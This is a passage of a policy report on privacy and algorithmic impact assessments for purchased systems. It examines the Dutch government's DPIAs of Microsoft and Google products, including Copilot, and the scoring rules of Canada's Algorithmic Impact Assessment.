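*Privacy impact assessments in the wild* (Iwaya, Alaqra and colleagues, 2024) collects 45 studies of how organisations use such assessments. It includes the voluntary assessments that came before the GDPR, and 11 of the studies are chapters of a single 2012 book. Several contributors described assessments that began after the organisation had fixed the design and spent most of the money, when changes were limited and costly. The GDPR made early assessment compulsory, but organisations do not necessarily comply. Zarrabi, Wagner and Boiten held focus groups with privacy professionals in January 2018, before the GDPR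 applied, and again in November 2019. In *Changes in Conducting Data Protection Risk Assessment* (2023), they report that participants in the second round still associated private companies with privacy work done after the fact.

One institution told the EDPS in 2020 that it could not always finish a DPIA before signing the contract for a product, because it needed the supplier's cooperation and the supplier had no obligation to cooperate until it had signed. After signing, the buyer has lost most of its bargaining power. The institution's solution was to make high-risk contracts conditional on a successful DPIA and to write the duty to cooperate into them. Another respondent suggested withholding the first interim payment until the DPIA was complete. A small deployer could easily copy either clause if the supplier wanted the business enough to accept it.

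An early DPIA may also describe a product that the organisation never used, because functions are added and dropped during development and testing. Later review is therefore important. Of the 29 respondents surveyed by Hansen and colleagues, 17 reviewed a DPIA when the process changed, 16 did so at least once a year, and two never did. Review that depends on the deployer noticing a change is a weak safeguard when an AI system's provider updates the model remotely.

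### Do suppliers supply the facts?

In Hansen and colleagues' survey, 25 of 29 deployers requested information from the outside processors involved, and 20 asked them for a list of risks and measures. But only four included processors on the assessment team, and only eleven involved outside parties in describing the processing, where the supplier's knowledge matters most. The most commonly named main difficulty was the complexity of the processing (23 of 29), followed by lack of time (17).

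The survey did not cover what suppliers answered or whether their answers were true. Hansen and colleagues doubt that cooperation at this level is enough to uncover risks that arise from how several companies' systems fit together. The few comments on suppliers' answers are unfavourable. One respondent complained that third parties lacked knowledge, and one EU institution told the EDPS that it sometimes had difficulty getting all the necessary information when outside processors were involved. This matches what Berrick heard from companies buying AI, but none of this evidence shows how often suppliers fail to answer.

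The documents the EDPS read point to a different problem, that a deployer may accept whatever it receives. García Sánchez warned institutions against simply copying service providers' documentation when they choose protective measures. A copied passage gives only the supplier's general account of its product, with nothing about the deployer's staff or the people in its files. Hiring consultants to write the DPIA did not solve this either, as none of the best practices the EDPS identified in 2024 came from an outsourced assessment.

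Large buyers can use DPIAs to negotiate changes to a vendor's products, as the Dutch government did with Microsoft, but few deployers have the purchasing power of a national government.

Even suppliers lack some of the missing facts. The professionals in Zarrabi and colleagues' focus groups found it easier to judge the severity of a harm than its likelihood. One data protection officer said in November 2019 that they were still making "an educated guess", as they had been before the GDPR. Participants wanted a central collection of incidents from many organisations, similar to what insurers use, so that they could look up how often things go wrong. The idea suits AI systems well, because two hundred benefits offices that pooled the errors they found in the same product would learn more about its error rate than any of them could alone, without needing the model's weights. The second round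 of focus groups had only ten participants, some of whom had attended the first, so it can show that skilled people guess but not how common guessing is.

### Do DPIAs change projects?

Participants disagree about whether data protection impact assessments (DPIAs) are useful. One institution told the European Data Protection Supervisor in 2020 that its DPIA had helped it think the processing through, identify risk scenarios and improve the quality of the work. Another reported that its managers saw no benefit and did DPIAs only because the data protection officer insisted. One data protection officer had noticed that colleagues toned down the risks, or chose measures for the institution's convenience, and did not document these decisions.

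Documents can sometimes show that a written DPIA did not make a project safer. García Sánchez found one that referred to "possible measures" without naming any. Others ignored risks that they had themselves identified, or left out risks that had appeared in the earlier screening. It is harder to show from documents that a DPIA did make a project safer. Even if it lists sensible measures, the engineers may have planned them anyway, or nobody may have carried them out. Iwaya and colleagues list the lack of follow-up as a problem in its own right.

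To show that these assessments have an effect, researchers would have to compare project plans from before and after an assessment, or similar projects with and without one. Iwaya and colleagues found no evidence that strong in the 45 studies they reviewed, and concluded that the effectiveness of the assessments still lacked strong empirical support. Only four of the studies were quantitative, all surveys, and most of the evidence came from case studies and expert opinion.

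The closest thing to a field test is a German project in which Friedewald and colleagues tried out a DPIA method in twelve trials with companies and public authorities. Hansen and colleagues summarise the results as mixed. A DPIA could support decision-makers and developers, but it took considerable resources, and technical, organisational and legal staff had trouble understanding one another. Iwaya and colleagues add from the same work that the preparation stage often revealed how little the people in charge knew about their own data processing. That discovery is useful in itself, and an organisation can make it without a supplier's help. The trials also exposed a conflict of interest, since the organisation pays the assessor and expects loyalty. Because researchers ran the trials, the results show what a DPIA can do with expert support, which most deployers don't have.

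Defenders of the DPIA can reply that it should not be judged by whether it changes the project. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Data Protection Impact Assessments* tells organisations that they cannot eliminate every risk and that the process helps them make informed decisions about which risks are acceptable. On this view, an organisation might do an excellent DPIA and be right to leave the project unchanged.

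Defenders of DPIAs also value the written record. Many of the studies that Iwaya and colleagues reviewed describe assessments as a way to hold an organisation to what it promised, because a regulator can compare the document with what the organisation does. I think this is their strongest argument, and the EDPS's own work supports it. The EDPS could establish that 37 DPIAs fell short only because the institutions had written them and had to hand them over. Courts can use the record too, as an English court did when it found a police force's DPIA on facial recognition inadequate. The public can make much less use of it. Two of Hansen and colleagues' 29 respondents worked for organisations that publish their DPIAs, and only eight of the 72 EU institutions had a policy of doing so.

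Defenders also claim that DPIAs involve privacy staff earlier. In 2020, 19 of the 28 data protection officers who answered the EDPS's question were "very much" satisfied with their role. Zarrabi and colleagues' participants agreed that awareness had improved since the GDPR, though more of the need for data protection than of what to do about it. But 45 of the 79 DPIAs from 2024 documented any input from the data protection officer, and management sometimes overruled it. Only three of the 79 recorded that the institution had consulted representatives of the people affected.

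Article 36 consultations are meant to catch the projects that remain dangerous, but deployers seldom request them. Several institutions told the EDPS that they had never consulted it because their measures always reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The EDPS had expected few consultations, but more than it received. Deployers have an incentive to avoid consultation, which can delay a project by weeks and end in a ban, and an assessor can avoid it by rating the remaining risk as "medium". Such a rating would be hard to prove wrong, because likelihood is often a guess and many of the 2024 DPIAs did not explain how the institution had arrived at its scores.

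### New templates and a pending reform

In spring 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, adopted a common DPIA template, which it announced in *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026). Public consultation ran until 9 June. After that, the EDPB expects every national authority to start adopting the template, either as its only standard or as a model for its own form. The first version has a field for processors and sub-processors in its opening pages, and later parts cover secondary uses of the data and the technical means of processing.

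A common form should help with the weaknesses that the EDPS found, if its designers follow the survey evidence. In both surveys, the best assessments came from checklists with full written instructions, examples and counterexamples, especially where the assessor had to justify each tick. Spreadsheets produced worse assessments, and templates built around information security made it difficult to record other kinds of risk.

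In the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law published on 19 November 2025, the European Commission also proposed changing Article 35. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the EDPB would draw up EU-wide lists of processing that does and does not need a DPIA, along with a template and a method. The EDPB and the EDPS welcomed common rules but wanted the EDPB to control them, according to the legal news site Lexgo. Common lists would leave less room for screening decisions like the one on staff health.

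None of this is law yet, so deployers must follow the current Article 35. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 21 October 2026 and announced it in *Digital rulebook* (2026). It will next negotiate with the European Parliament, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Members of the Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR proposals, according to the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS.

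Lists and templates will not make a supplier answer questions. A regulator could identify an unresponsive supplier by comparing what many deployers left blank on their DPIA forms. But someone would first have to collect the forms, because the GDPR does not require deployers to submit a DPIA unless they consult the regulator or the regulator asks for it.

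## The Dutch government's assessments of Microsoft and Google products

A single deployer can do little when a supplier leaves its questions unanswered, so Dutch public bodies question suppliers jointly. An office in the justice ministry, now called SLM Rijk, manages the central government's dealings with Microsoft, Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services. SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch education and research institutions, does similar work for its members. Since 2018 these bodies have commissioned DPIAs from the consultancy Privacy Company on Microsoft Office, Google Workspace (Gmail, Docs, Meet and related programs) and Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant. Office and Workspace are mostly ordinary software, but they pose the same problem as a bought AI system because much of their processing happens on the supplier's computers, where customers cannot inspect it.

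### Testing from the outside

*DPIA Google G Suite Enterprise* (Nas and Terra, 2021) combined several kinds of evidence about Google Workspace, then called G Suite. Nas and Terra began with scripted scenarios, which are fixed lists of actions for a tester to carry out in the product. Because the testers know exactly what they did and when, they can match any record they find later to the action that caused it.

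Nas and Terra also captured the data that left their devices. Traffic capture shows what a program sends and where, even if the documentation is wrong or incomplete. Here it showed that the contents of a sentence were sent to Google Play, Google's app store. But it cannot show what the supplier's servers store or do with the data afterwards. To find that out, they examined the log files and filed requests under Article 15 of the GDPR, which entitles people to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them. They filed the requests after running the scenarios, so they already knew some of what the answers should contain.

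Finally, Nas and Terra compared their findings with the contract and public documentation and sent Google detailed written questions. Google insisted that it used customers' content for only one purpose, to provide the service as instructed. Nas and Terra counted eight purposes, and possibly 20, from the contract and Google's privacy policy, without needing source code.

### What Microsoft and Google changed

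Privacy Company's 2018 report on Office covered diagnostic data, the records the software collects about how people use it. The Next Web (2018) listed six remaining high risks, a rating under data protection law that is unrelated to the AI Act's high-risk category. The risks included that Microsoft could unlawfully store sensitive material, for example from the subject lines of e-mails. Microsoft had not limited what it would use the data for, could add new types of collection at any time, and sent data outside Europe. It also presented itself as only a processor, although the assessors considered it jointly responsible with the government.

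SLM Rijk could press for changes because it negotiated for about 300,000 government workstations, according to Privacy Company's *Impact assessment shows privacy risks Microsoft Office ProPlus Enterprise* (2018). The new terms barred Microsoft from using diagnostic data to recommend products that a customer had not bought or used, unless the customer asked. They also gave the government audit rights, and the government committed to a yearly check by an independent auditor, with a public summary. Privacy Company reported in 2019 that Microsoft had made many technical changes to Office worldwide, so customers outside the Dutch government benefited too.

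The result was good for the desktop programs and poor for the rest. Privacy Company concluded that no known high risks would remain if administrators followed all the advice, which included avoiding the browser version and the mobile apps for the time being. At least three of the iPhone and iPad apps sent usage data to an American marketing company that specialised in predictive profiling, and neither users nor administrators could stop them. A year later, Privacy Company's reassessment of the browser and mobile versions, *Assessment MS Office 365 Web & apps* (2020), found six high risks, which Microsoft promised to address.

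Google started from a worse position than Microsoft. Nas and Terra found ten high risks in July 2020, four of them about unclear purposes or missing information, and concluded that neither Google nor the government had a legal ground for any of the processing. Google's response reduced the number to eight, according to The Register's *Dutch government* (2021). The government then consulted the Dutch data protection authority about the remaining risks, which deployers seldom do. Privacy Company's *Dutch Government Consults Data Protection Authority on Privacy Risks of Google Workspace* (2021) announced the consultation in February.

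By the summer Google had agreed to a new contract. The deal could help it win government customers, since most government bodies used Microsoft and SLM Rijk had ordered the assessment to see whether Google could be an alternative. Google also had school customers to lose. According to *Update DPIA report Google Workspace for Education* (2021), 52% of Dutch primary schools and 36% of secondary schools used Workspace. The agreement also averted possible enforcement action by the authority, according to Privacy Company's *Google mitigates 8 high privacy risks for Workspace for Education* (2021).

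In 2020 Google had refused to supply an exhaustive list of the purposes for which it processed personal data, but the new contract contained one. Google may process personal data on the government's behalf for three purposes: to provide and improve the services, to fix security problems and bugs, and to deliver updates. It may use diagnostic data for seven purposes of its own, such as billing and preventing abuse, but not for advertising or profiling. Google also built an inspection tool that lets administrators see the diagnostic messages sent from users' devices, but only those from the last 24 hours.

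Nas and Terra (2024), in *Updated verification report Google Workspace Enterprise*, checked whether Google had kept its promises. A June 2021 update had listed nine high risks, and they found that Google had removed each one or reduced it to low. They also noticed that a Google privacy notice still allowed the company to use diagnostic data to recommend other products, which the contract forbids. They rated this as low risk because the contract prevails over the notice.

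This is stronger evidence that assessments can change a product than anything Iwaya and colleagues found in their 45 studies. The same testers examined the product before and after, and the contract changed on the points they had raised. The main weakness is that the same firm recommended the measures and judged whether they had worked.

The work also took years. Google says it cooperated with the Dutch government and education sector for three years. *New findings verification review Google Workspace Enterprise* (Nas and Terra, 2024) describes five more processing operations, found during verification, that could have led to high risks. Google took or promised measures on those too. A deployer that had relied on the 2021 agreement without retesting would not have known about these operations.

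### Copilot and the facts nobody could establish

Microsoft 365 Copilot drafts text and summarises documents, e-mails and meetings inside Word, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft programs, and can draw on an organisation's internal files. In December 2024 Privacy Company found four high risks in its data protection impact assessment (DPIA) of Copilot. SLM Rijk attributed them mainly to Microsoft's lack of transparency in *M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA* (2024) and told government bodies they could not yet use Copilot lawfully, although small, controlled pilots could continue. SURF gave its members similar advice.

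*IBD Notitie m.b.t. DPIA MS Copilot* (2025), a summary by the Informatiebeveiligingsdienst, the information security service for Dutch municipalities, describes each risk. In the table below, "usage data" means the diagnostic data that Copilot generates.

| High risk in December 2024 | What the assessors could not establish | What Microsoft did or promised | Rating in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
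| People cannot see the data held about them | What the incomplete, incomprehensible answers to access requests meant | A reading guide, and an explanation of empty fields | Low |
| Copilot generates wrong or incomplete personal data | What Microsoft's own accuracy measurements showed, and how its content filter works | Talks on accuracy, and changes to the interface to encourage checking | Medium |
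| Microsoft does not document the usage data | Exactly which data it collects, and whether it keeps parts of users' prompts | More detailed documentation | Low |
| Long storage makes it possible to re-identify people | Which data Microsoft keeps, and for how long | A limit of 18 months, with exceptions such as security | Medium |

Before the 18-month limit, Microsoft could formally keep usage data for as long as someone remained a user, plus 180 days. For a long-serving municipal employee, that could be more than ten years.

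The assessors treated missing information as a reason for a high rating, whereas many of the DPIAs that the EDPS read gave no basis for their scores. A matrix that combines likelihood with severity, like the one in *Hands on tips and tricks DPIA DTIA* (Nas, 2023), makes it easier to treat missing information this way. A serious harm counts as high risk unless its likelihood is "very small", and an assessor cannot honestly call a likelihood very small when the supplier will not disclose the facts. The rule gives suppliers a reason to disclose them, but only if customers act on the rating.

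Computable reported at the time that SURF would withdraw its negative advice if Microsoft took suitable measures. Microsoft answered with a letter, which Belghmidi published in *Microsoft commitments to M365 Copilot DPIA*. In it, Microsoft set a deadline of 4 April 2025 and stated that in return it wanted to "enable SLM to advise positively to its constituents". It also expected SLM Rijk to amend the DPIA to show that Microsoft had addressed the concerns. That expectation could have compromised the assessment, but the assessors kept two risks at medium.

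In its letter, Microsoft committed to the 18-month retention limit, but on accuracy it offered only to "discuss", to "investigate options" and to provide "insights" into its practices. Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025) nevertheless lowered the accuracy risk from high to medium, while noting that Microsoft's measures were not yet enough or that nobody could yet verify them. The downgrade rested partly on interface improvements that Microsoft had announced but not yet delivered. I find this rating the least convincing of the four new ones, because Microsoft had changed little that directly affected whether the answers were right.

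The latest reassessment left the overall advice unchanged. In *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed*, an update Microsoft posted on 27 May 2026, Kimmijser (2026) confirms that accuracy and retention remain medium risks. Microsoft argues there that Copilot complies with the GDPR's accuracy principle because it supports users and does not decide for them. This makes the user's review the main safeguard, but the original DPIA concluded that users were too likely to miss errors about people.

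### Data flows and answers

Traffic capture can show in detail what data a product sends, but it does not measure the quality of the product's answers. During the 2025 tests of Copilot, it recorded 208 types of diagnostic message, according to PPC Land's *SURF downgrades Microsoft Copilot education risks to medium while privacy concerns persist*. The testers found errors in the answers by reading them. When asked about international data transfers, Copilot suggested five recent papers with different titles but gave the same source reference for all of them, an article in the testers' files. Such examples show that the fault exists, but not how often it occurs.

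A university could measure how often Copilot's summaries are wrong without Microsoft's help, by having staff check several hundred of them against the original documents. But the result would apply mainly to that university, because Copilot's answers depend on the files it can access. Many municipalities keep outdated information, which the Informatiebeveiligingsdienst identifies as a considerable source of error.

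SURF chose an easier approach and asked institutions to send it copies of all complaints about inaccurate personal data or wrong filtering. Pooling complaints is sensible and may reveal errors that a single institution would dismiss as one-offs. However, the complaints cannot be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody counts the correct answers and people do not complain about errors they have not noticed.

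The filters are harder to assess. Microsoft applies one to harmful content, and the assessors could not tell whether it respected European human rights or suppressed subjects that are controversial only outside Europe. A newer filter is meant to stop Copilot from judging employees based on workplace messages. When Privacy Company updated the DPIA, Microsoft had published only four sentences about this filter's purpose, and customers could not turn it off or adjust it. Customers can see when Copilot declines to answer, but not which other answers the filter changed.

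SLM Rijk also tried to assess more than data protection. The law did not require a FRAIA, the Dutch government's broader assessment of algorithms and fundamental rights, but SLM Rijk began one to gain experience with the method. It stopped before finishing because the method was less suitable for a general-purpose system. A FRAIA assumes an algorithm with a known purpose, but Copilot might summarise a meeting or draft a letter rejecting a benefits claim. SLM Rijk said it would look for additional methods and for guidance from the EU's AI Office and the national regulator. The most experienced joint buyer in this report therefore had no working method for assessing Copilot's effects on rights other than privacy.

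### Who can use the results

The DPIAs are public, so an institution with no specialists can start from a report of more than 200 pages that somebody else paid for. *Eerste UT'ers mogen aan de slag met Copilot365-AI* (Kuipers, 2026) describes how the University of Twente prepared a pilot for 250 staff. The university's chief information security officer acknowledged the remaining privacy risks but pointed to the thorough existing assessment, and the university wanted to get its data security in order first.

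That local work matters because a central DPIA cannot cover each organisation's files. If a municipality has set access rights too loosely, Copilot may show employees documents they should never see. Microsoft sells tools for labelling sensitive files, but the Informatiebeveiligingsdienst found that most municipalities do not use them because they take so much time and effort. The DPIA recommended not using Copilot until Microsoft took certain measures. To suit local needs, the Informatiebeveiligingsdienst limited this advice to uses involving personal data, so staff could still use Copilot to draft an announcement for a town event.

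Reusing an assessment in another country is less straightforward. Denmark's agency for public finance and management, Økonomistyrelsen, wrote its own 245-page DPIA of the same product, *Konsekvensanalyse vedrørende databeskyttelse* (2026). Sahota's *"Build Your Own" M365 Copilot DPIA templates* (2025) introduces ready-made templates from Microsoft. These save more work, but they let the supplier frame the assessment of its own product.

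The approach also works on suppliers smaller than Microsoft. According to Dutch IT Channel's *AFAS past HRM-software aan na kritisch privacyonderzoek SURF*, SURF found fourteen high risks in Profit, a widely used personnel and payroll system, in July 2026, and the supplier, AFAS, began adapting it. In each of these cases, the buyer represents many customers of the same product. Kimmijser calls Copilot the only AI product in the Netherlands to have gone through a full DPIA. Even if that claim is a sales pitch, central assessors have clearly reached only a small share of the AI products that Dutch public bodies could buy.

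The benefits office with its fraud score could copy part of this. If two hundred offices bought the score together, they could pay for one assessment, refuse to sign until the provider answered, and include a right to retest in the contract. By capturing traffic, they would learn whether claimants' data went to companies that should not have it, but they would still need to check random claims to find the score's error rate.

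## Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

Canada's federal government uses a scored questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), whereas the Dutch assessors tested products in detail and then rated each risk by judgement. A department that wants to automate a decision, or part of one, answers 106 questions about the system. An online tool adds up the points and places the system at one of four impact levels. The level determines many of the safeguards the department must adopt, such as having a human make the final decision. The department doesn't have to test the product before filling in the form, so a small department can use the method as easily as a large one.

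The duty to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment comes from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The Treasury Board is the cabinet committee that oversees how the federal government runs, and the Secretariat is its staff. The directive took effect in April 2019, and departments had to comply from April 2020. As an internal government rule, it binds federal departments but not banks, provincial hospitals or private employers. An AI bill died in Parliament in January 2025, which left Canada without a comprehensive federal AI law, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a proposal for adapting American risk-management guidance to Canada.

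The directive covers any system that makes or supports an administrative decision, one that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive applies even if an officer makes the final decision and the system only supplies a score or a summary. One of its examples is estimating the probability that a transaction is fraudulent, so the benefits office would have to complete an AIA for its fraud score if it were a Canadian federal department.

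### From answers to a score

The Secretariat's official guidance page, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, lists 65 questions that measure risk, worth up to 169 points in total, and 41 that measure what the department does to mitigate it. The last column of the table shows how fully a department could answer the risk questions about a system it had bought.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points | What the buyer can answer |
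|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Nearly everything, from its own plans |
| System | 9 | 17 | Most of it |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Little without the provider |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | Everything |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | Most of it, though comparing results across groups takes a trial |
| Data | 16 | 55 | Its own input data, but not the training data |

Most of the points therefore depend on things the department knows or could find out. The algorithm itself accounts for less than a tenth of the total.

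The 41 mitigation questions are worth up to 77 points. They cover, for example, whether the department consulted the people affected, logs each decision and lets clients challenge the result. If the department earns at least 80% of these points (62 or more), the tool deducts 15% from the risk score. The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level. Up to 25% is Level I, 26 to 50% is Level II, 51 to 75% is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV.

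The deduction can lower the impact level of a system near a boundary. A system with 100 risk points is at Level III (59%), but with enough mitigation its score falls to 85, which puts it at Level II (50%). At the design stage, many of the mitigation questions are about what the department will do, so it can earn the deduction with promises. It must complete the form again before launch, when those questions are about what it has done.

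### What each level requires

The requirements below come from the 2023 text of the directive. The deputy head is a department's most senior official.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside review | None | One expert | One expert | Two experts |
| Final decision | The system may decide alone | The system may decide alone | A human | A human |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head | Treasury Board |
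| Notice to the public | None | Plain notice | Notice and published documentation | Notice and published documentation |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |

The Secretariat has since revised the directive again, and *SCITUS* gives 24 June 2026 as the deadline for existing systems to comply. The Secretariat's draft of that revision, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), proposed that a senior official also approve systems at Levels I and II and that staff be trained at every level. It kept the rule that a human makes the final decision at Levels III and IV. *Law at the Speed of AI*, a legal paper published in November 2026, describes that rule as a current requirement.

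Some duties apply at every level, including testing the data and model for bias before launch, monitoring results, and telling clients how to challenge a decision. The biggest change comes between Levels II and III. At Levels I and II, a department may let the system refuse a benefit without anyone looking at the case.

### When the department does not know the answer

Under the tool's guidance, a department that does not know the answer to a question should select the option with the lowest score.

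Suppose the benefits office's fraud score would get 90 points if the office knew every fact. That is 53% of 169, so the system belongs at Level III. But 8 of the points depend on facts the provider withholds, such as whether the model uses protected characteristics like age or keeps learning while in use. The office follows the rule and selects the lowest-scoring options, so the total falls to 82, or 49%, and the system becomes Level II. The office no longer needs a human to make the final decision or the deputy head to approve the system, so it could let the fraud score stop payments automatically. It would also no longer have to publish plain-language documentation about the system or send its staff on a course.

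Losing the same 8 points can be even more harmful lower on the scale. A system that should score 50 belongs at Level II, but a score of 42 puts it at Level I, which doesn't require review by an outside expert, who might have noticed that the answers were missing.

A department adds points to a system's score if the algorithm is a trade secret, and again if it is hard to interpret or explain. However, the whole algorithm area is worth only 15 points, and secrecy can also hide answers in the data area. A system whose provider refuses to explain it could therefore score lower than one whose provider admits to using protected characteristics.

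The rule can also produce false answers if taken literally. One question is who collected the training data, with options ranging from the department itself to a foreign government or a private third party. In a published assessment discussed below, the answer "Your institution" earned one point, which is probably the minimum. If so, an office that did not know where a provider got its training data would have to claim that it had collected the data itself.

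The Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) has a better solution for two of the most important questions, whether the training data represent the clients and whether they contain biases that could lead to discrimination. A department can answer "Unsure" to either question but must explain why, so anyone who reads the published form can see the gap. The document does not show how many points "Unsure" adds, so it is unclear whether a department that admits it does not know gets a higher score than one that answers "Yes, representative" without much evidence.

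The lowest-score rule is cautious on mitigation questions, where a low score means fewer safeguards. If the benefits office had 90 risk points and 64 mitigation points, it would qualify for the deduction, which would bring it down to 76.5 points (45%) and Level II. But if 4 of the mitigation points depended on whether the provider's logs record which model version produced each score, and the office did not know, it would have to give itself none of those 4 points. With 60 mitigation points, it would lose the deduction and stay at Level III.

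The rule is defensible at the design stage. A department that has not yet chosen a product cannot know much about its algorithm, and if every unknown counted as the worst case, most early drafts would be rated at the top levels. The second assessment, before launch, is supposed to fill the gaps. This works for a system the department builds itself, but a buyer may know no more about the training data at launch than it did at the start.

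Privacy Company took the opposite approach to Copilot and kept its risk ratings high until Microsoft supplied the facts. The Canadian tool could do something similar without pushing every draft to Level IV. It could calculate the score twice, once with the lowest answers to the unknown questions and once with the highest, and apply the stricter level at launch if the resulting levels differed. Providers would then have a reason to answer, because their customers would otherwise face more requirements.

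### Peer review as a check on the form

From Level II upwards, an outside expert should catch wrong or missing answers. According to the Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025), the reviewer should first compare the answers with the available information and confirm the impact level. If the answers are wrong, the reviewer should stop until the department has dealt with the problem. The department must collect the provider's documents for the reviewer. The suggested list is ambitious and includes the source code, the model's measured performance, where the data came from, and any licence restrictions.

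Reviewers should have access to the model "where possible", so they may not see the system, and they don't have to reproduce its results. If the provider gave the department nothing on a subject, the reviewer has nothing to compare the department's answer with. The department also chooses the reviewer and may pay them. The guide lists payment as a possible conflict of interest that the department must manage, a problem the German DPIA trials also had. But the reviewer comes from outside the project and the department must publish at least a summary of the findings, so the review is still a stronger check than anything in the EU's fundamental rights assessment.

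### The right to inspect proprietary software

Unlike either European assessment, the directive also requires the government to keep the right to access and test automated decision systems that use proprietary software, including every released version of the proprietary components. The government may also authorise outsiders to review and audit these components. The 2023 text required the provider to deliver all released versions to the department, which had to store them safely. The clause dates back to at least the 2021 version.

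This is valuable to a deployer. If a claimant sues in 2027 over a payment stopped in 2025, the government could test the version that produced the score, even if the provider has since replaced it several times. Casper and colleagues' arguments for deeper access also apply here.

However, the government can use this right only when necessary for "a specific audit, investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding". Completing an AIA is not on the list. A department might argue that its assessment counts as an examination, but a provider could easily disagree. The clause also concerns software components, and it is doubtful whether that term covers training data. Several of the questions that a buyer cannot answer depend on training data.

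The right also depends on the contract. The tool's guidance advises departments to ask their lawyers whether licences and trade secrets could limit their ability to access and test a proprietary system. A department can insist on an access clause when it commissions a system, but this will be much harder with a standard product that a large company runs on its own servers, where there may be no released version to hand over. The law firm Osler notes that the duty to comply falls on the department, but suppliers still have to consider whether their products come under the directive.

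It is difficult to establish whether any department has used this right. Departments must publish their assessments and peer review findings, but the directive does not require them to publish requests for access to a provider's software.

### An assistant for pay cases

Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* shows how a department fills in the form. The department has a large backlog of pay problems among federal employees, many caused by the government's Phoenix pay system. The department developed a prototype AI assistant that gathers the facts of a case, compares them with official procedures and recommends next steps to a compensation agent, who makes the decision. At the time of the assessment, the prototype ran on synthetic data and handled cases more than a year old about employees who had temporarily filled a higher-paid position.

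The system received 54 risk points and 37 mitigation points. The mitigation points were enough for a 15% deduction, so the final score was 46 and the system was at Level II. The department used an older version of the form, whose mitigation questions must have been worth at most 46 points in total, compared with 77 today.

The answers about data contributed at least 25 of the 54 points. The department got 12 points for technical connections, 4 each because the system uses several data sources, takes data from a connected device and links to other IT systems. The ratings for effects on rights, dignity, privacy, health, economic interests and the environment totalled 6 points. The department got 1 point for reporting that it had not checked whether its use of personal information matched its existing privacy assessments.

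The department's reasons for its ratings are also weak. It rated the effect on people's economic interests as "little to no impact", although the assistant advises on what employees are owed and the department had described those employees as particularly vulnerable. It cited cost savings and faster resolution of cases, but did not mention that an employee could be paid the wrong amount because an agent accepted bad advice. It rated the effect on health and well-being as moderate because compensation agents would enjoy their work more. The question is meant to measure potential harm, so the department wrongly added a point or two to the risk score for a benefit.

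The design-stage assessment was meant to predict what the finished system could do, even though the prototype could not harm anyone while it used synthetic data and the department would have to repeat the assessment before launch. Like the EU institutions with their security cameras, the department missed a harm that it could have seen for itself, and none of these mistakes came from secrecy.

The department promised that agents would make every decision, but the directive did not require this at Level II. If the department later decided to let the assistant close simple cases by itself, it would have to update the assessment, but the system might well remain at Level II.

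The department answered "No" to the questions about trade secrecy and difficulty of explanation. The first answer is hard to judge because the form at that time had no question about who had developed the system, so readers of the published assessments could not reliably identify the systems that departments had bought. The Secretariat proposed adding such a question in 2024. The 2025 wording covers who developed and configured the system, and whether it is open source, custom-built or a standard commercial product.

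### How many assessments exist

Departments were slow to start using the tool. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*, an early article on the tool, relayed a newspaper report that only one assessment had been submitted, by the Treasury Board itself. The Open Government Portal has later entries from the Public Health Agency in 2021, for recognizing vaccination certificates in its ArriveCAN travel app, and from Veterans Affairs in 2022, for a mental health benefit. Kaye's *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, an article for the non-profit World Privacy Forum, reported that departments had published 22 assessments by August 2024, more than five years after the directive took effect. Nearly half came from the immigration department.

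In November 2025 the government published its first register of AI systems, with 409 entries. It is tempting to compare this with the 22 assessments and conclude that departments ignore the directive, but the comparison does not work. Many registered systems fall outside the directive for one of these reasons:

- The system does not support a decision about anyone's rights or interests. Spam filters and chatbots that direct people to government websites are examples.
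- It only applies fixed legal criteria, such as a minimum age, without replacing anyone's judgement.
- The department developed or bought it before April 2020 and has not significantly changed it.
- It is still in development or in a test environment.
- The organisation is exempt. The Canada Revenue Agency, for example, is excluded by the law that created it, and so its fraud detection system can be on the register without an AIA.

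The register does not show how many of its systems require an assessment. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries and found that 86% of the systems were for internal use, 44% were in development and 39%, or about 160, were in production. Internal systems are not necessarily exempt, since a risk score that only officers see can still influence a decision about a member of the public. Some of the systems in production clearly support such decisions. For example, one employment insurance system identifies claims where a recalculation would change nothing, and the employment department has published an assessment of what appears to be the same model.

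The total is also too low, because only 42 organisations appear on the register, while the directive applies to about 97. According to the OECD, the register is an early version that the government compiled from existing material, including AIAs, access to information requests and answers to parliamentary questions. A system not mentioned in any of these sources could be missing from both lists. So nobody outside the government can calculate a compliance rate from the published figures, and people inside may not be able to either.

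### What the register says about bought systems

The register is more useful for showing how much departments depend on outside companies. A witness told a parliamentary committee that most departments buy their AI systems instead of developing them, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. Das and colleagues report a more even split, with departments developing 43.3% of the systems in-house and external companies supplying 38.1%, or about 156 systems. Microsoft supplied 46.

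Canada mostly misses the opportunity those 46 entries present. The directive makes each department responsible for its own system, and there is no equivalent of SLM Rijk to question the company once on behalf of them all. The register does at least show which departments could do this together.

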